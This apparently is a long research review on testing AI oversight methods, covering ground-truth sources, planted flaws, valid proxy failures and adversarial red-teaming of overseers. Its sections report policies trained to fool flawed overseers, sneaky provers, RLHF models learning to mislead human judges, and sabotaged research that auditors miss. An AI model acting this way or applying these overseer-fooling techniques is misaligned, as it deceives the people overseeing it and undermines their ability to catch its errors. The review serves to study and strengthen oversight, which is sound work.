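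## How to know that an answer is bad when the overseer does not

Both designs need ground truth that the overseer lacks. In an adversarial evaluation, the red team also trains its policy on this ground truth, so a mistake in it can change what the policy learns to do. If the security specialists in the data-centre example wrongly believe that an encryption routine is dangerous, the red team's policy will learn to use that routine everywhere. The engineer will approve the code, and the company will record a failure of oversight even though the code is safe.

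### Experts and slower checks

The most direct source of ground truth is a person who knows more than the overseer, but expert review is slow. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade proofs written by AI. They spent two intensive days on a kind of review that usually takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, which is a common standard at mathematics journals. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores depended partly on judgement.

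Expert ground truth is typically weakest on borderline cases. Researchers can limit scoring to clear cases, but then they learn little about subtle harm.

Another way to know that an answer is bad is to use a check that is too slow or expensive for training. Suppose a security firm needs two days, at $1,000 a day, to examine one code change properly. Examining 200 changes for a test would cost $400,000, which a large company can afford. Examining 100,000 changes during training would cost $200 million. A proxy failure is then any change that looks fine to the engineer but that the firm finds to be bad.

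*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) shows how much a better check can matter when sorting language models' accurate answers from their fabrications. The researchers' first check looked for matching phrases and signs of refusal, and was right only 68.8% of the time. For example, it did not count "not a real syndrome" as a denial. They replaced it with programs that verified settled facts and a language model that classified the open-ended answers. The new check agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 randomly chosen items. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, and the reviewer was one of the paper's authors.

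An expensive check can also miss the same problems as the cheap one. If the security firm relies on the scanning tool that the engineer already uses, both will miss any flaws the tool misses, and the test will count changes with those flaws as safe.

### Restricting what the overseer knows

Sometimes nobody is an expert in the setting where developers want to use the model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give the example of mathematicians who want a model's advice on a new subfield and worry that they wouldn't recognise deliberately bad advice. The mathematicians could test their oversight method in number theory instead. The overseers would be people who know as little about number theory as the mathematicians know about the new subfield, and number theorists would supply the ground truth.

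This requires two groups of people and a field of similar difficulty. The match between the fields is the weak point. Overseers may find it easier to expose a bad argument in number theory, which has textbooks, than in a subfield where nobody has yet written down the standard mistakes.

Researchers can create a gap in knowledge more easily by hiding information. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, proposes tests in which the judge does not see all of an agent's actions, to simulate the limits of human oversight. The tester has the full record and can score the judge against it.

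A judge who lacks a fact has a different problem from one who has all the facts but can't understand them. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate helped most when it gave judges facts they lacked. A test that relies on hiding text from the judge could therefore make debate look more useful than it would be for an engineer who can read every line of the code but can't understand it.

The tester can also restrict the overseer by date. In backtesting, the tester picks a past situation and gives the overseer only the information available before a cutoff date. For example, a model forecasts how a political crisis will develop over two months, and an overseer judges the forecast from documents written before the crisis. The tester already knows what happened. The same approach works for research projects that finished after the model's training data ends.

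Past events have known outcomes that a tester can use as answers, but the model may have read about the outcome, the overseer may remember it, or someone may have added it to an old web page. The outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, because an event that is correctly given an 80% chance will still fail to happen one time in five. When the model gives research advice, a tester can compare it only with experiments that somebody ran, so there is no recorded result for good advice to try something else.

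The supply of suitable projects also shrinks each time developers train a model on newer data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which provides more test cases because more research counts as new. But this doesn't meet Shlegeris and Greenblatt's requirement that developers test the model they plan to use.

### Planting flaws

Testers can also insert flaws into sound work and record what each flaw is and where it is. In the data-centre example, a specialist might take 100 changes that have passed a careful review and remove a permission check from 50 of them. The tester can then score whether the engineer rejected each change and whether they found the missing checks.

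A model can plant flaws with little effort, but experts still have to confirm that each flaw is real and harmful, and that the unaltered work is sound. If a supposedly clean change already contains a hole, an engineer who finds it and correctly rejects the change will lose marks. The larger problem is that planted flaws may not resemble the ones a deceptive model would choose, because a specialist plants the flaws that come to mind, while training against the engineer favours flaws the engineer overlooks.

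Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest of this kind for safety research. A red team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team tries to catch them with the help of other agents. The researchers want the results to include a catalogue of the errors the blue team misses and how serious each kind is.

### GPQA and FindTheFlaws

GPQA was for several years a convenient test set for sandwiching, because its questions separated experts from other educated people. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answer 65% of its 198 hardest questions correctly. Skilled non-experts reach only 34% with web access, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. A model that scored about 50% would have fallen between the two groups, as sandwiching requires, and an oversight method would have had a 31-point gap to close.

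By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 96.3%, far above the experts. Researchers can still tell a model to argue for a wrong option and see whether a judge notices. But if the judge rejects the argument, they can't tell from the answer key whether the judge found the error or guessed.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by collecting long solutions with expert notes on their flaws. The collection has five datasets and about 2,400 solutions and arguments that annotators marked as reliable. The researchers asked language models to decide whether a piece of reasoning was correct or flawed, and to name the flaw. They scored the first task by F1, with correct solutions as the positive class, and the second by the share of flaws that a model named correctly.

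| Material | Reliable samples | Correct or flawed: best model / baseline | Naming the flaw: best model / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.34 |
| GPQA questions with flawed solutions written by experts | 382 | 0.80 / none | 0.69 / 0.79 |
| University-level theorem questions | 190 | 0.87 / none | 0.87 / 0.91 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 1,266 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
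| US law, annotated by sentence | 40 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Lojban, annotated by sentence | 120 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Surgery, annotated by sentence | 212 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.85 |

The baseline for the GPQA and theorem questions is a model, OpenAI's o3, which the researchers showed both the correct and the flawed solution and asked to find the first error. It still disagreed with the expert who wrote the GPQA solutions about a fifth of the time, so some apparent failures to find a flaw are disagreements about where the flaw begins. For medicine, the baseline is a single clinician, while several clinicians contributed to the ground truth. The models did much better than the single clinician, who would therefore have been a poor standard for a sandwiching experiment here.

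The models also ranked differently on the two tasks. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. If the experiment had recorded only verdicts, the three would have seemed equally good judges. A judge that can reject bad work without finding the flaw may be relying on a cue, such as a hesitant tone, that a deceptive model could learn to avoid.

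The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and several had already reached the baselines. Recchia and colleagues argue that the collection is still useful for experiments with weaker judges. On several tasks, Llama 3.3 70B did worst, another model did clearly better, and either the experts or the best model did better still. Researchers could use Llama as the overseer, the middle model as the system it oversees, and the annotations as ground truth.

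The researchers also list two weaknesses in the scores. The planted errors may be distributed differently from those of a deceptive model, and the Claude model they used to decide whether a named flaw matched the expert's description may be biased toward some ways of describing an error.

### When a proxy failure is valid

Some harm leaves no evidence for a tester to score. If the data-centre model gained access to a server and used it secretly, the company might never find out. Shlegeris and Greenblatt solve this by attaching a visible result to the harmful act. The red team trains the model to write code that the engineer approves and that, when run, deletes a particular file on a server the model isn't allowed to use. The tester then only has to check whether the file is gone. Each check takes almost no work, but the company first has to build a safe copy of the data centre to run the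 code in.

The deleted file is a proxy for the break-in that the company fears. For it to be a valid proxy, the model must be able to get away with the deletion if, and only if, it could get away with the break-in. This condition has to hold in both directions:

- If the model could get away with the break-in, it could also get away with the deletion. If this is false, the red team may fail at the deletion while the real attack would succeed, so the company is wrongly reassured.
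- If the model could get away with the deletion, it could also get away with the break-in. If this is false, the red team may succeed because the proxy was too easy, so the company gets a false alarm.

The example passes both tests because deleting the file and carrying out a real attack share the same difficult step, which is gaining the ability to run commands on the server through code that the engineer reviews. After that, the model can run one obvious command or a series of subtle ones. A model that could break in unnoticed could also delete the file, and a model that deleted the file had the access it would have needed for a real attack.

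Small changes to the set-up can make the test task harder or easier than the harm it stands in for. If the server alerts the engineer whenever a file disappears, the model might be able to copy passwords unnoticed but not delete the file, and the test would be falsely reassuring. If the file is on a badly protected test server, the model might be able to delete it but not copy passwords, and the test would be falsely alarming. AISI's related rule for sabotage experiments is that the harmful task should not require tools or permissions that the ordinary work doesn't need. Otherwise the defenders can catch the sabotage by flagging any use of those tools, which would not help them against a saboteur who doesn't need them.

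The condition fails for the programming arguments in *FindTheFlaws*. The company might use a second model to review code and fear that it will reach the right verdict for a false reason. For example, the model might reject a dangerous change but blame a harmless line, so the real hole remains after the repair. A tester might use arguments with the wrong verdict as a proxy, because they are much easier to score. Recchia and colleagues tested both kinds. The best model correctly explained what was wrong in 77% of the arguments with a wrong verdict, but in only 40% of the flawed arguments with a right one. Human programmers scored 60% and 26%.

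An overseer with the model's record would catch most of the proxy failures and miss most of the failures that the company cares about. An overseer who misses the proxy failures will probably miss the others too, because someone who misses a wrong verdict is also likely to miss a bad reason for a right one. Part of the difference may come from disagreement among the programmers, who often described the errors differently. Even so, the comparison suggests a way to check a proxy before relying on it. Testers can find a second kind of failure that is closer to the real one and that they can score at least once, however much work that takes, and see whether overseers catch both equally often.

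Proxies of this kind work better for drastic acts than for poor effort. Testers can make a break-in delete a file, but they have no equivalent for research advice that is slightly less helpful than the model could have given. They also have to imagine what the model might do. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think coming up with a deceptive strategy is much easier than carrying it out, so people should be able to anticipate what models somewhat more capable than themselves would try. They expect this to stop working eventually.

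### Policies that contradict each other

One test requires no knowledge of the right answer. The red team separately trains two policies, each to earn the overseer's approval, while making their answers as incompatible as possible. Suppose one policy reports that some code is safe to connect to the internet, and the other reports that the same code lets any visitor read the company's files. If the overseer approves both reports, then the overseer has approved at least one false report, even if nobody knows which one it is.

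The number of contradictions also gives a minimum for how many wrong answers the overseer approved. If the overseer approves incompatible answers to 40 questions out of 100, at least one answer in each of the 40 pairs is wrong, so at least one of the two policies is wrong on 20 or more questions. Both answers in a pair could be wrong, so the true number of wrong answers may be higher.

The company has to pay for two training runs and for someone who can recognise a contradiction. Recognising a contradiction is usually easier than finding the truth, but people can still make mistakes. For example, they might think "use library A" contradicts "use library B", when both recommendations may be sound. The argument works only if the answers cannot both be right.

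Oversight can be bad even when the red team fails to produce a contradiction. Suppose the engineer firmly believes that an outdated encryption method is secure and marks down any report that questions it. Every policy trained on the engineer's verdicts will recommend the outdated method. The red team will find no contradiction, because the engineer accepts only that wrong answer. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would therefore use the test only alongside others that have ground truth.

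Agreement between separately built models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, an answer they agree on has about a 94% chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 80%. Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect AI agents to make the same errors, including common training data and weights, and training against the same reward model.

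This matters because researchers often use one model's verdicts to judge another's. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a frontier model that had not been calibrated to experts agreed with their consensus far less than a calibrated one did, and repeated changes to its prompt did not close the gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark that came to depend on model verdicts. People had scored the material in 15 of its 54 directories. The researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then had it label the other 39. For most of the benchmark, a high score therefore means agreement with that model. The paper discloses this, although it mainly argues against using model judges as ground truth.

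### When models overtake the experts

When models become better at mathematics than the people who wrote an answer key, they can help find errors in it. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard problems with answers supplied by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the four tiers of difficulty. These made up 42% of the set, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

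Errors in the answer key are a nuisance when ranking models, but they are more serious in a test of oversight because they can make a worse overseer score higher than a better one. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, and the key is wrong on 10% of them. An overseer who rightly approves every answer will score 90%. An overseer who wrongly rejects only the answers that the key marks as incorrect, perhaps because of the same misconception that produced the key, will score 100%. As the model improves, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

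Later in the year, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. No expert could check the proof by reading it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

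A machine supplied the ground truth in this case, but people still had to establish what it had checked. Torres lists four questions: whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. A computer can largely answer the second and third. The first requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language, and an error there is the most likely to go unnoticed. Epoch AI faces the same issue in a newer benchmark of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Formal statements already existed for 50 of them, and the organisation used AI to write the other 18. These passed an initial review, but the staff are not Lean specialists and have asked for further checks.

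A formal proof can replace the experts who would have judged an argument, but only if someone can write down exactly what a good answer is. Nobody has a formal definition of good research advice or of a code change that is safe in every respect.

Epoch AI describes older benchmarks as having four features: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and experts who outperform the models. It considers this combination obsolete and proposes dropping one feature at a time. In tests of oversight, longer tasks make every expert check more expensive, and tasks that are hard to grade bring back the disagreements between experts. If the experts no longer outperform the models, the test needs another source of ground truth.

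### Experts who can rule answers out

One proposal uses specialists who each know only part of the subject. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions.

Each question has K possible answers, each in one specialist's field. The tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives the tester the right answer, and a "no" rules out a random one of the K − 1 wrong answers.

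Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the excluded answer. When the model is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This gives q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), which can be rearranged as:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

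An exclusion carries less information than a full label, which gives the right answer. To match the precision of one full label, the tester needs 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four exclusions with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues saw this difference in their experiments. On medical abstracts, they estimated accuracy at 70.4% from full labels and 68.8% from exclusions. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%, with an uncertainty of about 16 points on the second. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

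In these experiments, the researchers generated the exclusions from known answers instead of asking specialists, so every exclusion was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of exclusions rule out the right answer, a perfect model will appear 94% accurate with four options and only 70% accurate with 16. Specialists also have to be picked at random. If they mostly rule out options that no competent model would choose, q will be close to 1 and the model will look almost perfect.

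Yin and colleagues suggest that the method could help with debugging, where each engineer can confirm that a fault does not come from their own component. The data-centre company could use it to find out whether a model usually blames the right part of the system. The method would fail for a security hole that arises only from how two sound components interact, because each engineer could truthfully rule out their own component and no answer would be left.

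The method also needs a question with a fixed list of answers, which excludes most research tasks. For those, Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, would use two proxies already mentioned: tasks that only a specialist can judge, and research finished after the model's cutoff. With finished research, they suggest giving an agent a project's intermediate documents, meeting notes and code, then comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. Non-experts could also try to reproduce the known result with agents' help, while the researchers vary how the team is organised and how it reviews its work.

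Tasks for specialists will stop working as a proxy in any field where models overtake the specialists. Finished research stays useful as a proxy for longer, because new results keep arriving whether or not anyone could have judged the work beforehand. But a finished project shows only whether a conclusion was right, and a team can reach a right conclusion by bad reasoning. AISI also asks for datasets that resemble future alignment problems and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even do worse. Such tasks would stay difficult for longer, but AISI knew of no earlier work that had produced them.

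## Results of adversarial tests of overseers

Few researchers have trained a policy against an overseer in the way Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (April 2025) is the closest published attempt. It uses a word game, which let the researchers compute the right score for every move and choose exactly which flaws the overseer had.

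### The Codenames experiment

In the party game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and another guesses which words on the table it refers to. The simplified version had six good words and four bad ones. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B, a small language model, to give the clue. The guesser was a fixed program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, starting with the most similar, and stopped when it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed by then. With the clue "ocean", for example, the program might guess "wave", "ship" and "salt" and then the bad word "bank", for a score of 3.

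The overseers were also short programs. They could ask which of two words was more similar to the clue, and had to work out the score from the answers. A flawless overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer still, which gives exactly the true score. The researchers then built overseers with one flaw each:

- The lazy overseer ignores two of the six good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low.
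- The negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scores a clue too high.
- The biased overseer halves the similarity of two of the bad words, which also makes some scores too high.

The overseer worked under one of three protocols: no assistance, consultancy, or critiques. In consultancy, the clue-giver listed its target words, and the overseer checked whether the guesser would pick all of them. Laziness then did no harm, because the overseer no longer had to search the good words. In the critiques protocol, a second trained model made three objections, each naming a bad word it expected the guesser to pick before one of the targets. The overseer only had to check whether any objection was valid. Negligence then did no harm either, because the critic searched the bad words. Neither kind of assistance removed bias, because the overseer still compared the words itself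 and got some comparisons wrong.

### A reward for fooling the overseer

The original objective, α times the overseer's score minus (1 − α) times the true score, can weaken or reverse the policy's incentive to play well even when the overseer is right. If both scores equal S and α is 0.6, the policy earns 0.6S − 0.4S = 0.2S, so it has little reason to play well. If α is below 0.5, it earns more for bad clues even when the overseer can see that they are bad. An early version of the Codenames reward also changed the policy's reward when the overseer was right, and training produced worse policies even with a flawless overseer. A low true score was therefore not evidence that the policy had fooled the overseer.

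The researchers therefore chose a reward that changes only where the overseer and a flawless reference overseer disagree. A simple formula with this property is:

R = R_overseer + λ × (R_overseer − R_reference)

Here λ is the strength of the incentive. If the overseer and the reference both score a clue 4, the policy's reward is 4 whatever the value of λ. If the overseer scores it 4 and the reference scores it 1, the reward is 5.5 when λ is 0.5. Ordinary training would reward these two clues equally, but the incentive gives a higher reward for the one that the overseer overrates.

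The researchers compared the overseer with a reference overseer instead of the true score because of how they rewarded the policy under the assisted protocols, where the overseer only accepts or rejects a list of targets. If the reward were the number of targets for an accepted list and zero for a rejected one, a policy with three safe targets would add a fourth only if it were more than 75% sure of it, since it would be risking 3 to gain 1. Policies trained with this reward named a single target. The researchers instead made the reward grow exponentially with the number of targets, so that adding a target required about the same confidence however long the list was. Rewards on this scale don't match the true score even when the overseer makes no mistakes. Subtracting the true score would have penalised policies for the difference in scale, and training did get worse when the researchers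 tried it.

### What the incentive revealed

The researchers tested the trained policies on 4,096 random games, with these average scores:

| Assistance | Overseer's flaw | True score: no incentive / 0.75 | Overseer's score: no incentive / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.29 / 3.29 |
| None | Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 2.40 / 2.30 |
| None | Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 4.22 / 4.00 |
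| None | Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 4.26 / 3.94 |
| Consultancy | None or lazy | 3.11 / 3.11 | 1.46 / 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.10 / 2.04 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.14 / 2.12 |
| Critiques | None, lazy or negligent | 2.95 / 2.87 | 0.78 / 0.80 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 / 2.40 | 1.90 / 2.12 |

With assistance, the overseer's score counts a rejected list as zero, so it is on a lower scale than the true score. For assisted scores, only the change within a row is meaningful.

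Without the incentive, the experiment is ordinary sandwiching, and critiques seem to add little for a negligent overseer. The true score is 2.95 with them and 2.78 without. At an incentive of 0.75, the true score is 2.87 with critiques and 1.73 without. If the flawless overseer's 3.29 is the ceiling, critiques close 33% of the gap in the first comparison and 73% in the second. Without critiques, adding the incentive lowered the true score by more than a third but the overseer's own score only from 4.22 to 4.00, so a developer who saw only the overseer's score would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

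Accuracy can be misleading here. The lazy overseer's accuracy rose from 49% to 66% when the researchers added the incentive, even though the clues got worse. This overseer tends to underrate clues, so the policy could reduce the disagreement by giving clues that were as weak as the overseer rated them.

Critiques did not protect the biased overseer. The trained policy's true score fell from 2.60 to 2.40 while the overseer's score rose. That drop is fairly small, but it was much larger with a search program the researchers wrote, which sampled candidate clues and chose the one with the highest reward. Against the biased overseer with critiques, adding the incentive cut the program's true score from 2.25 to 1.16. The trained policy's 2.40 therefore depends partly on the strength of the red team. The researchers think the search may have exploited noise in the guesser's similarity measure.

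### What a toy game can establish

The game shows that two oversight methods can look similar after ordinary training but differ greatly under attack, and it gives a working example of a reward that reveals the difference. It doesn't show that critiques would help a careless person, because, as the researchers acknowledge, their code determines which flaws each protocol removes. With critiques, the negligent overseer never has to do the task it does badly, so it behaves exactly like a flawless one. The small drop from 2.95 to 2.87 is mainly evidence about the critic, which could have missed the bad word that mattered.

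The game also made the critic safer than it would be in practice. One reader pointed out that the best objection always names the bad word that determines the true score, so a critic can't win with an objection that is compelling but wrong. In Kenton and Janzer's debate training, by contrast, critics without a length limit won almost every time by writing long objections. The researchers gave the incentive only to the clue-giver and did not look for a clue-giver and a critic that cover for each other, as a red team testing the whole system would.

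The same reader distinguished fooling an overseer from deliberately doing poor work, and suggested a different reward for testing poor work. The policy would minimise the reference score while keeping the overseer's score above a threshold. This reward is closer to Shlegeris and Greenblatt's search for the worst policy that passes. The reader expected it to give different results, such as the policy exploiting the lazy overseer under consultancy, which it had not done under the original reward.

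Applying the results to people requires an argument about the mechanism. In the researchers' example, a person judging a draft law has an assistant that could read the whole text and predict its effects, leaving the person to decide only whether those effects serve the law's stated aims. Skimming would then matter less, but a biased view of the aims would matter as much as before. The researchers suggest that spreading the judgement over several people might help if their biases differ, but they see no easy remedy if everyone shares the same bias. Similarly, a critic would not help the engineer who firmly trusts an outdated encryption method much.

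### Provers trained to mislead

Earlier work trained misleading models in order to improve the overseer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a large language model as a "prover" that solved school mathematics problems and a much smaller one as a "verifier" that predicted whether each solution was right. The prover learned to convince the verifier with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions.

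To measure the verifier's robustness, the researchers trained separate attackers and counted the training steps each one needed to succeed. For two of the three kinds of attack, success meant that nearly all the attacker's solutions were wrong but scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Attackers generally needed more steps with each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with about 1% of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with about 0.1% remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

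In the main study, 75 people also judged some of the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. In a flawed pilot, ten people judged sneaky solutions less accurately as the rounds went on, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their scores.

The helpful prover wrote more readable solutions but reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the answer right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. With small models, the pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a version of the original method scored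 22.3%. Some of the difference between the two methods may arise because the prover in the original method had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

Since the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, the second model often had to present a wrong answer. The reward discouraged it from making wrong answers convincing. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the results. Their work therefore reduces the resources the method needs without adding evidence that it protects human overseers. Both versions need correct answers for training.

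### Ordinary training on human approval

Kirchner's sneaky prover was instructed to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback could unintentionally lead a model to mislead people. They trained one model to answer questions about stories from QuALITY and another to solve programming problems. For the stories, they tried a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and a general one based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. The programming reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

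The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers about the stories, with three minutes each, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes each. They compared how often people approved the model's wrong answers before and after its training, using only questions that it got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
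| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. People weren't paying less attention either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained model's code was harder to read, which pushed the students to rely on tests they wrote, and many wrong programs passed all of those tests.

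The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the new model's wrong programs. A method that catches a model deliberately trained to deceive may therefore not catch one that learned to mislead as a side effect.

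Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The training process cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model did not have enough information to answer. The reward models were never given the stories. A model trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, even though it can't learn to give correct ones.

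Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy did not, disappeared. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the earlier pattern did not return. The missing text therefore cannot be the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, which had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

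The original researchers defended the set-up in a reply published in a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the stories to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable way to study a weak overseer, but it does not fit their paper's claim to have used standard training practices, and their paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld stories.

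The critique does not undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these policies. The flawed training accidentally produced the kind of policy that a red team looks for. This matters for Shlegeris and Greenblatt's plan to correct the reward model with fresh human judgements. The policies that had exploited the reward also misled people, so such judgements would have confirmed some of the reward's mistakes. But these people had only a few minutes and no AI assistance, so the result applies more to a hurried reviewer than to a careful review process.

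### Planted flaws in research proposals

Planting flaws in advance takes fewer resources than training a policy to find them. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) does this for machine-learning research plans, with a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of proposals, a subset of which is public. Language models wrote the first proposal in each pair from an experiment in a well-regarded paper, then made a second version with one flaw, such as tuning one of the compared methods more than the others. The flaw typically changed about 2% of the text.

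Each model had to pick the sounder of two proposals. It got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if refusals count as mistakes. Order had a large effect on some models. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of single presentations but chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

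Models often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. When the more capable models chose correctly in only one order of presentation, their explanation in that order identified the flaw in over 86% of cases, so they had not simply guessed. In the other order, a model might excuse the same flaw as standard practice, or prefer the flawed proposal because it described its procedure in more detail. Telling models that one proposal was flawed helped them on difficult pairs, as did giving them separate reviews of the two proposals. The reviews are more useful in practice because they don't require knowing that a flaw exists.

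An overseer usually sees one proposal, without a sound copy for comparison. When models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the original a higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This figure is a better guide than the 77.9% to how the model would perform as a reviewer.

Some of the apparent mistakes come from invalid pairs in the benchmark. Reviewers with graduate-level training checked a sample, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from it that 86% of the pairs are valid. Among the reviewed pairs that three leading models had all failed, only 66% were valid. The researchers had also removed pairs that were easy for some models, which lowers the scores and acts as a mild search for flaws that models miss.

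People also find it difficult to judge complete projects. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research. The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

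## How to tell whether the red team was strong enough

The result is easy to interpret when overseers miss sabotage, as the auditors did in Shenoy and colleagues' study. But if the red team finds no harmful policy that the overseer approves, the overseer may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

Suppose the data-centre company thinks there is a 50% chance that its engineer has a blind spot that a model could exploit. A failed search lowers that chance to about 9% if the red team would find such a blind spot 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would find one 20% of the time. The company therefore needs evidence of how likely the red team was to find a blind spot, as well as the result of the search.

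### Why a search can fail

The red team may have stopped training too early. In a 2026 experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained a small model to accept false statements about health, although it could answer the same questions correctly itself. They then rewarded it for catching lies. Over the last three measurements, its success rate rose from about 58% to 64% to 74%, and was still rising when training ended after 6,380 steps. A copy that skipped the first round of training had levelled off near 90% long before. Anyone who ended the run early would have badly underestimated the model. The model recovered even more slowly when the judge often failed to penalise it for accepting a lie, so mistakes in the red team's ground truth can also weaken its search.

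A red team can check for this by seeing whether the reward was still rising when training ended, and by repeating the training for longer and from other starting points.

Sparse reward is a different problem, because more training may not help. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already earned the model a high reward. If each attempt has probability p of producing a successful attack, the chance of seeing at least one in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100,000 attempts, a red team can expect about ten successes if p is one in 10,000, but has about a 0.01% chance of seeing even one if p is one in a billion. The red team can tell which case applies by checking the training records for how many harmful changes the engineer approved. If there were none, the algorithm had no success to build on, and the red team could give partial credit for steps towards an attack or start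 from examples that people have written.

The proxy failure may also have been too hard for the model. If the model cannot write code that deletes the protected file even when nobody reviews the code, the engineer's review was not what stopped it. The red team should run the same training without an overseer, by setting α to 0 in the training objective. If the model then succeeds, the review was what stopped it before. If it fails, the company needs an easier proxy or a better training method.

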